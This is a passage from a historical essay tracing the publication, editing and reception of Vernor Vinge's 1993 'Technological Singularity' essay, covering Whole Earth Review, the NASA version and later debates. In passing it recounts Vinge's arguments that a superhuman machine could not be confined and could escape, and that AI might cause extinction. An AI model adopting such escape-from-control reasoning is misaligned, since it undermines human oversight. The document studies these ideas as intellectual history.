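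Brand then closed the business while it was doing well, to see what would happen. In 1974, having found nothing better to do, he revived it as a magazine called *CoEvolution Quarterly*, which became *Whole Earth Review* in the mid-1980s. He edited it until 1984. Kevin Kelly followed him, and Howard Rheingold took over in 1990.

Brand was guest-editing in 1993 because Rheingold was finishing a book on virtual communities. Rheingold came back for no. 80 and signed its editorial, so he presumably ran no. 81 too. If so, he made the final decision to print an essay that Brand had requested. The essay may have appealed to him because Vinge argued that people vastly underestimated the power and influence of the internet.

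The magazine carried no advertising, and its publisher, POINT, was a nonprofit corporation. Brand described the magazine's formula as following an editor's curiosity and staying out of the writers' way. He wrote that his own issue just collected what he had found most interesting and available that winter. The invitation is therefore rather weak evidence about Californian culture, since an article could get into such a magazine because one editor had liked a novel.

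### NASA and the space colonies

The magazine's connection with NASA long predated its connection with Vinge. In 1966 Brand campaigned for the agency to release a photograph of the whole Earth, and the first *Catalog* had a NASA satellite picture on its cover. No. 79 reproduced that cover on its back for the anniversary.

In the mid-1970s *CoEvolution Quarterly* covered the ideas of Gerard O'Neill, a Princeton physicist who studied space settlements with NASA's support. O'Neill wanted large numbers of people to live in orbit, inside huge rotating structures built from lunar material and powered by sunlight. The rotation would simulate gravity by pressing people against the inner surface. Brand was enthusiastic about the plan, but he also printed objections from people who hated it. One was Wendell Berry, a farmer and writer from Kentucky, who saw it as a way for people to avoid changing how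 they lived on Earth. Brand published the debate as a book, *Space Colonies*, in 1977.

Readers of the magazine had been arguing about grand technical futures for almost twenty years without agreeing when it printed Vinge's essay, so their subscriptions aren't evidence that they wanted the future he described.

Vinge gave readers less to argue about than O'Neill had. Space colonies would not be built if taxpayers who disliked them refused to pay, but Vinge argued that refusal would not prevent superhuman intelligence. A reader who agreed with Berry would have had to answer that argument before it made sense to ask whether people should want such minds.

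### The issue Vinge missed

The essay would have fitted easily into Brand's summer issue. Whole Earth Review (1993) lists articles by Kelly on the cypherpunks, who wanted to protect privacy with encryption, by Jaron Lanier on making music in virtual reality, and by the science fiction writer Bruce Sterling. The issue also has reviews of *Snow Crash*, Neal Stephenson's novel about a shared virtual world, and *Nanosystems*, Eric Drexler's technical book on molecular machines.

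The issue opens with "Unthinkable Futures", an exchange between Kelly and the British musician Brian Eno. They had posted their ideas in a private conference on the WELL, an online community that Brand had helped start. The Global Business Network ran the conference. The network helped large organisations plan ten to twenty years ahead using scenarios, which are different stories about the future that planners can test their decisions against.

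In a note on the exchange in Whole Earth Review, Brand explains that scenario planning is meant to encourage responsibility but gains from "irresponsible thought". The usual scenarios are limited because they have to be plausible, and real events don't. This is a fair reason to consider an unlikely future, but it doesn't make that future any more likely, and a planner who considers many such futures still has to decide which are worth spending money on.

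One of Kelly's unthinkable futures was that computer power would reach a plateau, with the expected doubling slowing down and anyone who wanted more power having to pay for it. Vinge had described almost the same development as a sign that the Singularity would never come. Kelly's other unthinkable futures included a plague as deadly as AIDS that spreads by sneezing and an American education system that works. He evidently thought that people found it hard to imagine computers no longer improving at the usual rate. Readers who expected that improvement to continue already accepted the trend on which Vinge based his dates.

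Eno imagined a future in which genetic research makes it possible to create gifted scientists, great artists and supreme athletes, and everyone starves because there are no farmers, cooks or waiters. The joke applies to the biological route to superhuman intelligence that Vinge mentions. Each family might be acting sensibly in choosing a gifted child, but the result would be a disaster for all of them. Vinge's argument against a ban on superhuman machines has much the same structure, with governments in place of parents.

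Brand's praise of irresponsible thought resembles what Marc Millis told the engineers in Ohio. The NASA volunteers and the magazine's guest editor both deliberately held back criticism so that people would say things they might otherwise keep to themselves. Neither invitation shows that the hosts thought Vinge was right. The similarity also suggests that openness to wild ideas was not peculiar to the Bay Area.

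### What else was in no. 81

For a while it was unclear whether no. 81 would come out on time. In his editorial for the autumn issue, Whole Earth Review (1993), Rheingold explained that the magazine had fallen out with its printer, Publishers Press of Louisville, Kentucky. The printer had refused to print an obscene cartoon in a review of the satirical magazine *The Realist* in Brand's issue, even if that meant losing the business. Rheingold asked the printer to black out the cartoon and run a notice in its place, so readers would know about the censorship. He then started looking for another printer.

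This principle was expensive for a magazine that had been losing money for many years, because Publishers Press had underbid the next-best printer by $25,000 a year. Rheingold was also trying to balance the budget for a new *Millennium Whole Earth Catalog*, which he hoped would bring in readers. He wrote that he didn't know whether he could find an affordable printer in time to distribute no. 81 on schedule. He must have more or less managed it, because a copy of Vinge's article from an online newsstand dates the issue 10 December 1993, three months after the autumn number.

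Most of no. 81 is about subjects other than intelligent machines. According to the contents list in Whole Earth Review (1993), the first articles are Louise Rafkin's "Self-Defense as Curriculum" and Taylor Phoenix's "Mother vs. Molester". An article on true and false memories of child abuse follows, with reviews of books on the subject. The Livelihood section has Jeffrey Kaplan on corporations, Michael Gruber on Peter Drucker's account of a society after capitalism, and Joseph Rowe on sustainable farming and agribusiness in France. The Education section includes John Taylor Gatto's "We Need Less School, Not More".

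Vinge's essay begins on page 88, in the Technology section. The same section includes reviews of a Pentel pencil and of products called Slime and Wheel Peelers, all on page 53. The magazine had grown out of a catalogue of tools, so "technology" could include nearly anything useful.

The list gives the contributors for fifteen articles. Only two of them, Vinge and the neurophysiologist William H. Calvin, wrote about superhuman intelligence. Their articles and the reviews of Vinge's *Across Realtime* and *A Fire Upon the Deep* on page 95 take up eleven of the issue's approximately 130 pages. *Across Realtime* includes *Marooned in Realtime*, the book that had haunted Brand, and the novel before it.

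In no. 81 the essay followed several articles about protecting children and making a living, whereas in no. 79 it would have looked like part of a Bay Area enthusiasm for computers, encryption and virtual reality. Someone who bought no. 81 for those earlier articles may never have reached page 88. Regular readers had some preparation, though, because the autumn issue had reviewed *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, Ed Regis's book about scientists with ambitions of this kind, including Moravec.

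### Calvin's cautions

Calvin's "Cautions on the Superhuman Transition" appeared on pages 96 to 98, after Vinge's essay and the reviews.

Calvin was an obvious person to ask. He worked at the University of Washington in Seattle, where he had taught in the department of neurological surgery and was by then affiliated with psychiatry. His *CV* (Calvin, 2021) lists four earlier articles for the magazine, two on the evolution of thought, one on predicting eclipses and one on whether global warming might trigger a sudden cooling. He had not applied for a research grant since the early 1980s and lived on the royalties from his books about the brain, so he was used to writing for people outside his field.

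Calvin's research also bears on the essay's main analogy, in which Vinge contrasts human thought with natural selection. Calvin had been arguing since the 1980s that the two have a lot in common, and he called the brain a "Darwin machine". On his theory, the brain produces many possible sequences of action partly at random and selects among them in seconds rather than generations, so people can improve a new plan before they act on it.

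If Calvin was right, Vinge's analogy is closer than it looks. Human thought would be faster than evolution because it is a similar process in a faster medium, and a computer might be even faster.

The theory also suggests a limit on what speed can achieve, because selection works only if something sorts the good candidates from the bad. Several of Calvin's papers are about throwing. A person about to throw a stone can reject a poor plan because they have thrown things before and know roughly how stones fly. A machine could simulate a million throws in the same time, but if its model of how stones fly were wrong, it would only pick the wrong throw sooner. Correcting the model would require observing real stones, which take the same time to fall however fast the machine runs.

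The economist Robin Hanson later invited 34 people, including Calvin and Kelly, to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 of them did (Hanson, 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*).

### Who could have read it

*Whole Earth Review* printed its circulation in each issue. Brand's issue lists 22,586 copies sold by subscription and 12,888 from newsstands. The autumn issue lists 22,000 and 12,800, as does no. 83, for summer 1994. The magazine apparently did not update its count between those two issues, but no. 81 probably also sold about 35,000 copies.

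Rheingold gave a higher estimate in Whole Earth Review: about 25,000 subscribers and about as many newsstand buyers, or roughly 50,000 in total. He had no obvious reason to exaggerate, since he was explaining why even that many readers could not sustain the magazine. But he was giving round numbers in an editorial, so the printed figures are probably a better guide.

Even with 35,000 buyers, the magazine had more than 450 for each of the 75 people on NASA's attendee list. A single copy cost $7 that summer and autumn, while a place at the symposium cost at least $120. On numbers alone, the Sausalito printing put the essay in front of far more people than the Ohio talk did, even if most buyers skipped it.

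The circulation figures are not divided by state, so they don't show whether most of these readers were Californians. The editors were in California, but the subscribers may well have been spread across the country, and the magazine also quoted subscription rates for Canada and other countries.

Readers who wanted to argue with Vinge could write to "Backscatter", the magazine's letters column, but it had little room. In the spring issue (Whole Earth Review, 1994), the letters and the corrections both start on page 120 and the list of supporting subscribers starts on page 122, so the letters and corrections shared about two pages.

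None of the article titles in that issue mentions Vinge or the Singularity. The first article is Robert Rossney's "The New Old Luddites", named after the English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century. The books reviewed with it include E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class*. The magazine regularly featured people who distrusted technology, so it would be a mistake to read this as an answer to Vinge. The autumn issue, for example, had an interview with Neil Postman, one of the best-known American critics of technology.

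The spring issue also has an article by Kelly called "Hive Mind &c.", which, judging by its title, was closer to Vinge's idea that a network and its users might wake up as one mind. Rheingold wrote about civic networking, which he thought was a good model of what ordinary American communities might do with an information highway. The subject had also come up at Vinge's workshop in Ohio.

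## What changed between the two versions

Vinge described the magazine version as "slightly changed", which is accurate for most of the essay. Both versions have the same four parts in the same order, and most sentences match almost word for word. But the magazine version omits about 540 words, a little over a tenth of the essay, including some warnings. The magazine was published in Sausalito, California, so it is fair to ask whether the essay became more cheerful when it was edited for publication there.

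### The title and the abstract

NASA printed the essay as "The Coming Technological Singularity: How to Survive in the Post-Human Era", with a 52-word abstract. The abstract includes the sentence "Shortly after, the human era will be ended" and a question about whether people can guide events so as to survive. The magazine version is titled "Technological Singularity" and has no abstract.

The magazine version left out the abstract, so its readers never saw Vinge's bluntest sentence. They still read the same claim in other words, that "the Posthuman era" would begin within a month or two of the event and that humankind would pass from center stage. But they missed the more cautious form of the forecast, since only in the abstract does Vinge limit his prediction to the means to create superhuman intelligence.

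The magazine version probably has no abstract because abstracts are usual in conference papers but not in magazine articles, and Brand's introduction already prepared readers for the essay. The missing subtitle is harder to explain, because "How to Survive" would have suited a magazine that grew out of a do-it-yourself catalog. But the subtitle would also have led readers to expect instructions, and Vinge has few to give. He lists research projects and admits that he isn't sure they are safe.

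### The missing passages

The table lists, in order, the passages of seven or more words in the NASA version that have no counterpart in the magazine version. It leaves out rewordings and changes to the citations.

| Missing from the magazine version | Words | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| The subtitle | 7 | Warning |
| The abstract | 52 | Warning |
| Greg Bear's story, in which the major changes take hours | 16 | Detail |
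| New ideas now spread in eighteen months, not decades | 71 | Detail |
| Fictional laws against thinking machines, from *Dune* | 23 | Detail |
| Drexler agrees that superhuman minds threaten the human status quo | 12 | Warning |
| Drexler's confined machine is Good's machine "with a dose of caution" | 12 | Detail |
| A dog's mind might do better if somebody rewired it first | 19 | Detail |
| Asimov's dream of a "willing slave", and a universe of benevolent gods | 72 | Hope |
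| A hint that superhuman minds might physically abuse people | 9 | Warning |
| Some of the lesser minds would be more like whales than humans | 8 | Detail |
| Good's Meta-Golden Rule | 86 | Hope |
| Automating political meetings would entrench whoever makes the rules | 32 | Warning |
| The internet may bring about the Singularity before anything else | 10 | Detail |
| The "group mind" of Usenet keeps computer systems from breaking down | 35 | Detail |
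| Embryo experiments would interest people who study the developing brain | 14 | Detail |
| An internet that wakes up with all mankind could be a nightmare | 21 | Warning |
| Larry Niven's chilling picture of immortality | 11 | Detail |
| Thanks to John Carroll and Howard Davidson | 27 | Detail |

The nineteen cuts consist of six warnings, two hopes, and eleven pieces of technical or literary detail. The warnings outnumber the hopes three to one, but the hopes take up more words, 158 compared with 133. The detail comes to 246 words.

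The sorting is debatable. The law in *Dune* could count as a hope because it is an attempt to stop the machines, although Vinge mentions it only to say that such laws fail. On a broad reading, Bear's story, Niven's immortal and the internet's head start could also count as warnings. That would make nine warnings totaling 170 words, still close to the figure for hopes.

The cut with the most political content concerns meetings. Both versions propose software that would keep a networked team focused on its task and separate people's expertise from their egos. Only the NASA version limits the proposal to working teams and excludes politics. A reader of the Whole Earth Review version could have thought Vinge also supported using the software for political meetings, such as those of a town council.

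### Small changes of wording

Some of the rewordings matter more than the cuts:

| NASA version | Magazine version |
|---|---|
| The prisoner devises "helpful advice" that sets it free | The prisoner devises "a way to escape" |
| An informal reviewer points out the "rather sinister elite" | Vinge makes the point himself |
| AI research should not be "ignored or less funded" | AI research should not be "ignored" |
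| "We are seeing" the predictions of technological unemployment come true | "We will see" them come true |
| "Rampant technological optimism" | "Technological optimism" |
| "Sometimes" Vinge would prefer to watch from a thousand years away | He would prefer it, with no "sometimes" |
| The Singularity contradicts "some of" our deepest notions of being | It contradicts our deepest notions of being |

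The first change, from "helpful advice" to "a way to escape", weakens Vinge's case against confinement. The original phrase reminded readers that people would want to use the machine's answers. Without it, only the argument from speed remains. The new wording is shorter and plainer, and whoever wrote it may not have noticed that it dropped part of the argument.

Several other changes make the magazine version darker. In it, Vinge is less optimistic, he is uneasy constantly rather than occasionally, and the warning about an elite is his own. The change to the sentence on unemployment makes the essay less dark, because it moves a problem of 1993 into the future.

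The change of audience may explain why the three words about funding were dropped, and it is a simpler explanation than an editor's free-market views. Many of the people who heard Vinge in Ohio worked at a federal laboratory, and the words may have reassured anyone who worried when he praised an alternative to their research field. Few readers of a general magazine had a budget to protect. Without the words, though, Vinge no longer rules out moving money from AI to intelligence amplification.

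Many of the remaining changes are copy-editing. "I argue in this paper that we are on the edge" of a great change becomes "We are on the edge", and a forecast "based largely on" the hardware trend becomes "based on" it. Readers can quickly tell which version they have by checking the second phrase. One online bibliography lists the essay under its NASA title and quotes the NASA wording, but gives the page numbers from *Whole Earth Review*.

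### The science fiction in the back

Both versions list thirty sources. The NASA version numbers them all and cites them in the text, including the works of fiction. The magazine version has twelve numbered notes, none of them to fiction, followed by eighteen "Other Sources" that the text does not cite by number. Ten of those eighteen are works of fiction.

The magazine version moved all the references to science fiction stories to the back, so the main text names none, although it discusses science fiction writers in general. In his introduction on the first page, Brand nevertheless praised the paper for its many references to science fiction.

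The list also suggests that somebody made the shorter text by cutting sentences from a longer one. It still includes *Dune*, "Blood Music", "The Ethics of Madness" and *Vacuum Flowers*, though the sentences that relied on them are gone. Their presence would be hard to explain if the magazine text had come first and Vinge had added those sentences later for NASA.

The magazine version's reference list has one new entry, Isaac Asimov's 1942 story "Runaround". But the magazine text doesn't name Asimov and refers only to building rules into a machine's mind. Perhaps Vinge added the reference while the text still mentioned Asimov's laws, and a later edit removed the mention. If so, there were at least two rounds of editing, possibly by different people.

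The only entry removed is Vinge's request for help in tracing the Meta-Golden Rule. The closest source he could offer was some writing on "metalaw", a set of principles for dealing with extraterrestrials. The passage on the rule was also cut, which may be because he lacked a proper source.

### What stayed

The magazine version keeps almost everything that a reader would need in order to be frightened by the essay:

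- the window from 2005 to 2030, and the prediction of thirty years
- the argument that competition makes a ban useless
- the argument that nobody could confine a superhuman machine, though without the "helpful advice"
- physical extinction as one possibility, and the suggestion that it may not be the scariest one
- Drexler's remark that governments with nanotechnology might decide they no longer need citizens
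- the minds so single-minded that today they would be in a mental hospital
- the "rather sinister elite"
- the closing section on immortality, merged minds, and good and evil, with only small cuts

Both versions end with Freeman Dyson's statement that God is what mind becomes once it has grown beyond our comprehension.

### Length or ideology?

The cuts do not seem intended to make the essay more reassuring. They removed a hint of physical abuse but left in the possibility of extinction, two sentences earlier. They also removed the most attractive future in the essay, in which benevolent gods grant every safe wish, and which an enthusiast for technology would surely have kept.

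The magazine version omits the phrase "willing slave", but its closing section still includes the idea that people who stay unaltered might appear to be "masters of godlike slaves". The first phrase was therefore probably not cut for being offensive, unless an editor overlooked the second.

The magazine version lacks both warnings about computer networks and praise for them, which weakens the best case for an ideological edit. *Whole Earth Review* had close ties to the WELL, and its editor, Rheingold, had just been writing a book about virtual communities, which might have given the magazine a reason to remove criticism of networks. Two of the missing warnings, about political meetings and an internet that wakes up, concern the dangers of connecting people through computers. But the same version also lacks Vinge's praise for the Usenet group mind and his prediction that the internet might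 reach the Singularity first.

Whole Earth Review was also willing to print warnings about superhuman minds, and ran Calvin's "Cautions on the Superhuman Transition" in the same issue.

Saving space explains the cuts better. The essay was about seven pages long, so cutting 540 words saved roughly one page. Five of the missing passages, including the Meta-Golden Rule and the remark about politics, were entirely in parentheses in the NASA version, so they were easy to remove without disrupting the surrounding text. Others, such as the thanks and the abstract, are conventions of academic papers. A few cuts fit this explanation less well. Removing the statement that Drexler agreed about the threat saved only twelve words, and it made him sound less worried than Vinge had said he was.

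Readers who had only the magazine version missed Vinge's warning about software and political power, even if it was cut only to save space.

### Who made the cuts

The only direct evidence of who made the changes is a sentence in Brand's introduction to the article, which says that Vinge revised the piece and sent it along. Vinge was therefore responsible for at least some of the changes, but someone in Sausalito may have cut the article further when fitting it to the page. Neither man recorded who chose each cut. A marked-up manuscript or their letters to each other would be far better evidence than any count of warnings and hopes in the two versions.

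Vinge's later notes suggest that he had not changed his mind about much of the material missing from the magazine version. *The Transhumanist Reader*, a 2013 anthology, reprints the magazine text with comments he added in 2003. In them he brings back the Meta-Golden Rule (still without a source), Asimov's laws, Bear's story as an example of a hard takeoff, and Niven's as the most chilling picture of immortality. He does not bring back the willing slave, the remark about political meetings, or the nightmare of a waking internet.

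## How the essay circulated after 1993

Vinge kept the copyright in his essay but let others copy it for free. The magazine version on Hans Moravec's Carnegie Mellon pages has a notice under the title that allows anyone to reproduce the article for noncommercial purposes, provided they copy all of it, including the notice. The NASA version on Vinge's San Diego State pages has a broader notice, which permits verbatim copying and translation of the whole article "in any medium" and does not rule out commercial use.

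Vinge seems to have broadened the terms of the notice some time after Jan Kučera translated the NASA version into Czech. Kučera's translation, Vinge (1998), in *Singularita*, has the narrower terms, as does an English copy of the NASA version on another website, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*.

Both notices allow people to copy the article only in full, so anyone who wanted to shorten it for a new audience, as was done for *Whole Earth Review*, would have to ask Vinge. Both online copies also name the two venues, the Ohio symposium and *Whole Earth Review*, at the top.

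Copies turned up in places that neither NASA nor the magazine was likely to reach. The Czech translation was among a Czech university's course files in 2020. A Thai university put a printout of the English copy on a reading list, dated 2554 in the Buddhist calendar (2011). Somebody printed the same copy in January 2022 for a website about magnetic resonance imaging. Vinge wrote that he had been told of translations into Belorussian and Punjabi. One is on a site about web hosting and the other on a site about discount codes, and the site owners may have posted them more to get a link from a university than to reach readers.

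Where a copy is kept is a poor guide to which version it is. Moravec worked in Pittsburgh and had heard Vinge speak in Ohio, yet his pages have the text from the Californian magazine. Vinge lived in California but posted the Ohio text.

### The 2013 reprint and an issue that never appeared

*The Transhumanist Reader* (2013) reprints the *Whole Earth Review* version of the essay. The chapter has the magazine's short title and no abstract, and it uses the magazine's wording when Vinge's prisoner finds "a way to escape". The credit line suggests a different source, because it gives the essay's NASA title, the date of the symposium and the address of Vinge's web page, and does not mention the magazine.

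The comments Vinge added to this text date from 2003, ten years before the book, and he may have written them for the same magazine. In December 2002 the novelist Charles Stross (2002) told a mailing list that *Whole Earth* was devoting an issue to the Singularity the following spring, and that it had invited Vinge, Bruce Sterling, Jaron Lanier and Stross, among others. The magazine ran out of money before it could print the issue. According to Anarchivism's *Whole Earth Review*, the Winter 2002 issue was the last in print. Sterling appealed for donations to print the special issue, no. 111, and the magazine put some of the issue's contents online.

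The dates fit, and a magazine asking Vinge to look back at his essay would naturally have started from the text it had printed. If this guess is right, the magazine did more to preserve the essay than readers would gather from the book's credit line.

### The *Wired* interview

Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Whole Earth Review*, interviewed Vinge in 1995 for *Wired*, where he was executive editor. Kelly introduced Vinge as the author of *True Names* and asked him about the singularity as an idea in his books. Neither man mentioned the 1993 essay, NASA or *Whole Earth Review*.

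Vinge told Kelly that his apocalyptic vision was a narrow one. He said that if people ever made machines as smart as humans, making machines smarter than any human would be a small step. "That's the end of the human era," he said. He also said that things would be "completely unknowable" beyond that point. This claim is stronger than the one in his essay, where he describes several features that superhuman minds would probably have.

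When Kelly asked what time he would visit if he could travel to any time and return, Vinge chose fifty years into the future. By then, he said, either the singularity would have happened or people would know in detail why it couldn't. That year would be 2045, fifteen years past the 2030 limit in his essay, but the choice does not necessarily mean he had changed his forecast. He may have chosen a later year to be sure of finding an answer.

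Kelly then asked for evidence that a singularity was coming. Vinge offered Fermi's paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other intelligent life. He suggested that civilisations might destroy themselves or become too strange for us to interact with, and he increasingly favoured the second explanation because he could see humans becoming weird. This is weak evidence, since we would also see nobody if intelligent life were rare. Three years later, Vinge wrote that self-destruction would explain the paradox better than the Singularity would.

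Because of the interview, Vinge's forecast also circulated separately from the essay. The Elon/Pew Predictions Database, a collection of early statements about the internet, has an entry for the forecast that quotes *Wired*.

### The 1998 comments

The economist Robin Hanson organised the first careful discussion of Vinge's idea. In August 1998, writing from a University of California, Berkeley, address, he announced it to the Extropians, a mailing list for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. Under the plan in *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion* (Hanson, 1998), each commenter had up to 1,500 words, Vinge would answer them, and anyone on the list could then join in for two weeks.

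Hanson invited 34 people to comment, including seven whose work the essay lists as sources: Drexler, Dyson, Good, Minsky, Moravec, Stent and the physicist Frank Tipler. None of the seven was among the thirteen who commented, so the discussion lacked the people best able to judge whether Vinge had used their work well. The discussion did include an Australian, Damien Broderick, and two Swedes, Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg.

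Hanson's own comment was the most damaging to the idea of a runaway. He argued that people make the easiest improvements first, so the task gets harder as designers get better. Average scores on intelligence tests had risen greatly over the twentieth century, but at a steady rate. Computers had made engineers much more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, because their design tasks had become harder too.

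Unlike Vinge's analogy with evolution, this is real evidence. But it comes from a period when humans with roughly the same brains did all the designing, and Vinge's claim is about what happens once humans no longer do all of it. Hanson showed that better tools don't necessarily lead to runaway progress, but he didn't settle whether better minds would.

Hanson also disputed the claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. He argued that a goldfish can't understand us because it can't think abstractly, but humans can, so we should be able to understand a good deal about a mind more capable than ours, especially if it explains itself. Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this and had come to find such a level-headed view more plausible. He imagined a mind whose self-aware part was no deeper than a person's but had extraordinarily good "intuition", because so much went on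 beneath it. Vinge's own intuition still favoured the strong version of the claim, and he insisted that progress would at least be "qualitatively different (and less knowable)" than in the past.

Max More, who later co-edited *The Transhumanist Reader*, accepted that human-level AI would come but doubted that everything would then change within weeks. He argued that a superintelligence would need money, physical equipment and the cooperation of slower people and companies. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Vinge still thought the transition would be very fast, but wrote that a slow one would be "ever so much safer, and I hope for one".

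The physicist Michael Nielsen questioned whether superhuman machines would dominate us. He pointed out that humans and bacteria both have some claim to be the dominant species on Earth, because they mostly don't compete for the same things. Vinge liked the comparison and suggested that the best machines might prefer to live on the surface of a neutron star, but added that, unfortunately, there might still be "second and third rate superhumans" stuck in our part of the universe. This is a good answer, because people would still have to survive these lesser superhumans even if the most capable ones left them alone.

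Vinge was more explicit about extinction in these replies than in the essay. He told the novelist David Brin that the Singularity did not rule out the destruction of humanity. He also described an arms race between two states, which he thought "might be a real extinction event", and he added this scenario to the essay in 2003.

### Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Kurzweil

In his 1998 comment, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that his "first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity", and that his own guess had been exactly Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030. But he dated his commitment from when he read *True Names*. He later took the opposite view and became one of the best-known people warning that superhuman AI could kill everyone.

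Vinge felt "great emotional resonance" with this and distrusted it for that reason. He pointed out that many successful ideologies had claimed that something was both good and inevitable, whether or not either was true. His own essay claims only inevitability with any confidence, but he was right to be careful, because someone who thinks an event can't be stopped has a strong motive to decide that it will be good.

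Bostrom, a philosopher who later wrote *Superintelligence*, separated the idea of the singularity into three parts, which were very fast progress, superhuman intelligence and unpredictability. He rejected unpredictability as a mental block. He argued that if nobody could know anything about the world after the singularity, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well. He expected the outcome to depend on the values of whoever built the superhuman machine, unless they made a serious mistake and gave it values they didn't intend.

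The inventor Ray Kurzweil did more than anyone else to bring the word "singularity" to a general audience. Connect Magazine's *Singularity Hints* (2003) describes Vinge's 1993 talk and says Kurzweil had "taken on Vinge's mantle". It quotes a definition in which Kurzweil names Vinge and himself as people who use the word for accelerating technology that leads to superhuman machine intelligence. A website of Kurzweil's writings republishes the NASA version, Vinge (1993), in *What is the Singularity?* and introduces it as an academic paper from San Diego State's Department of Mathematical Sciences.

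The argument on the Extropians list shows how people could adopt the idea without citing Vinge. Hanson said he had asked about Vinge's version because discussions of the singularity otherwise broke up into lists of possibilities. Yudkowsky thought Vinge was correct but too abstract. A later message in the exchange, apparently also from Yudkowsky, describes Vinge as "the person who noticed" the Singularity, not its inventor. On this view, the Singularity is a fact about the world, so people can discuss it without citing Vinge, just as they can discuss gravity without citing Newton.

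### Vinge's later talks

Vinge's clearest ties to Bay Area institutions date from long after 1993. On 15 February 2007 he spoke at Fort Mason in San Francisco for the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking and was co-founded by Stewart Brand. Sterling had spoken there on the Singularity in June 2004. According to the foundation's summary, Sterling treated the Singularity as both a real threat and a fantasy worth "cruel dismemberment", and credited Vinge's novels and an early lecture with publishing the idea.

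In 2007, Vinge considered what might happen without a Singularity, because he thought a Singularity would make long-term planning impractical. He had presented his 1993 essay at a symposium paid for by NASA. He now saw three possible futures after an Age of Failed Dreams, in which software never catches up with hardware. Nations might return to nuclear confrontation and destroy themselves, population might fall peacefully and everyone become well off, or civilisation might repeatedly collapse and recover. He found the last much more plausible than the peaceful future. His remedy was to settle space, but only after the cost of reaching orbit, then $5,000 to $10,000 a kilogram, had fallen at least tenfold. He called talk of human spaceflight at those prices a "doubly gold-plated sham".

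Vinge also told this audience that he wasn't convinced AIs would exterminate humanity. He thought they would be wise enough to keep people as a backup, because human minds can work without a vast network. The host asked how long machines would be clever enough to kill us but not yet wise enough to keep us. Vinge answered, "About four hours." He may have been joking, but at the millionfold speed described in his essay, a machine would have more than 450 years to think in that time. His reasoning holds only if the machines could find no better backup than people.

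In 2012 Vinge gave a talk called "Group Minds" at Singularity University, which Kurzweil had co-founded. The school rented space at NASA's site in Mountain View, next to the Ames Research Center. Carol Stoker was working at Ames when she asked the panel in Ohio whether people wanted such a future. NASA leased the space to the school but did not sponsor it, so the location does not make the school a continuation of VISION-21.

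The same year, Vinge told an interviewer that his definition of the Singularity had not changed since 1993. Socrates quotes him as being impressed by crowdsourcing and by the internet and humanity as a combined system. The engineers at his workshop in Ohio had been interested in this route to the Singularity.

By 2012 a Bay Area school had taken its name from "singularity", the word Vinge popularised. That supports the weaker form of the Californian origin claim, that California mattered for the idea's following. But the idea was also spreading elsewhere. *Esquire* ran a short piece on it in December 2002, and Gizmodo reported on a special issue of the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* with essays by Vinge, Kurzweil and the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks.

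### Obituaries and AI companies, 2024–2026

When Vinge died in March 2024, writers disagreed about which of his works mattered most. *In Memoriam*, published by the science fiction writers' association SFWA, dates his popularising of the singularity to 1983, when his column appeared in *Omni*. Popular Science quotes both the column and the 1993 essay. Its quotations from the essay are the forecast of "technological means" within thirty years and the sentence about the end of the human era. Both passages come from the abstract, which only the NASA version has.

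The news of Vinge's death also led to the best evidence of who invited him to Ohio. In the comments on Slashdot's *Vernor Vinge, Father of the Tech Singularity, Has Died At Age 79* (2024), Geoffrey Landis wrote that he was "the technical chair who invited him to NASA". Landis was writing 31 years later, but he knew the event at first hand and had nothing obvious to gain. The invitation therefore came from a fellow science fiction writer, much as the one to Sausalito came from a reader of Vinge's novels.

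People who run AI companies now use Vinge's word "singularity" when speaking to bankers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a lecture called "Inside the Event Horizon" at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October 2026. Clark (2026) introduced the text in *Import AI 477* without crediting anyone with the word. He wrote that it was evident "we're in the early stages of the singularity" because AI had begun to work at the frontier of human science, sometimes autonomously.

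This does not meet Vinge's definition of the Singularity, though it would fit the start of the soft takeoff he described in his September 2005 talk for Accelerating Change 2005.

A month earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, used the occasion to talk to Kevin Kelly about singularities and raptures, 31 years after Kelly had asked Vinge about them. Gilman reports that Samuel Marks of Anthropic thought the people closest to the technology were the most alarmed and kept building it because of competitive pressure. Vinge had made nearly the same argument in 1993, but anyone working in such a race can notice the pressure, so the resemblance is not evidence that Marks had read the essay.

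### Which venue explains the spread?

Later writers cite NASA more often than the magazine. Vinge himself cited NASA in the 2012 interview and on his list of nonfiction. In 1998 Broderick opened his comment with two sentences from the abstract and credited them to the NASA symposium. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* gives the NASA title but names *Whole Earth Review* as the place of publication. In *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), a repost of his 2005 review, the economist John Quiggin credits Vinge and then Kurzweil with popularising the idea and names no venue.

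Five of the seven copies discussed here also have the NASA wording: Vinge's own, the Czech translation, the English copy that the Thai university printed, the one on the Kurzweil site and a recent reprint by The Decoder, an AI news site. Moravec's copy and *The Transhumanist Reader* have the magazine's. The seven are not a representative sample, but it would be surprising if a large majority of other copies had the magazine's wording.

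NASA printed the essay in a volume of conference papers, next to articles on space propulsion, but that doesn't mean the agency spread it. The magazine sold about 35,000 copies of a typical issue and probably gave the essay most of its readers in the first few months. After that, a back issue was hard to find, whereas anyone with an internet connection could read Vinge's page and legally copy it. Free copying online best explains why the essay kept circulating, and the NASA wording probably became standard because Vinge chose to post it. The agency's name may have helped by making a speculative essay look more official.

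Vinge's fiction is an alternative to all of these explanations. Brand came to the idea through *Marooned in Realtime* and Yudkowsky through *True Names*, and Kelly's interview was about the novels. Some of the people who did most to pass the idea on had already met it in a story, and the essay gave them a convenient statement of it.

Several records, if they survive, could show how the essay circulated. Visitor logs from San Diego State and Carnegie Mellon would show how many people read each version, and dated captures of the two pages would show which went up first. NASA's distribution list would show who was sent the proceedings. The largest gap concerns the AI companies, because a founder who says "singularity" may have got the word from Vinge's essay, from Kurzweil, from a novel or from a colleague. Only letters, reading lists or interviews in which founders were asked directly could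 show which.

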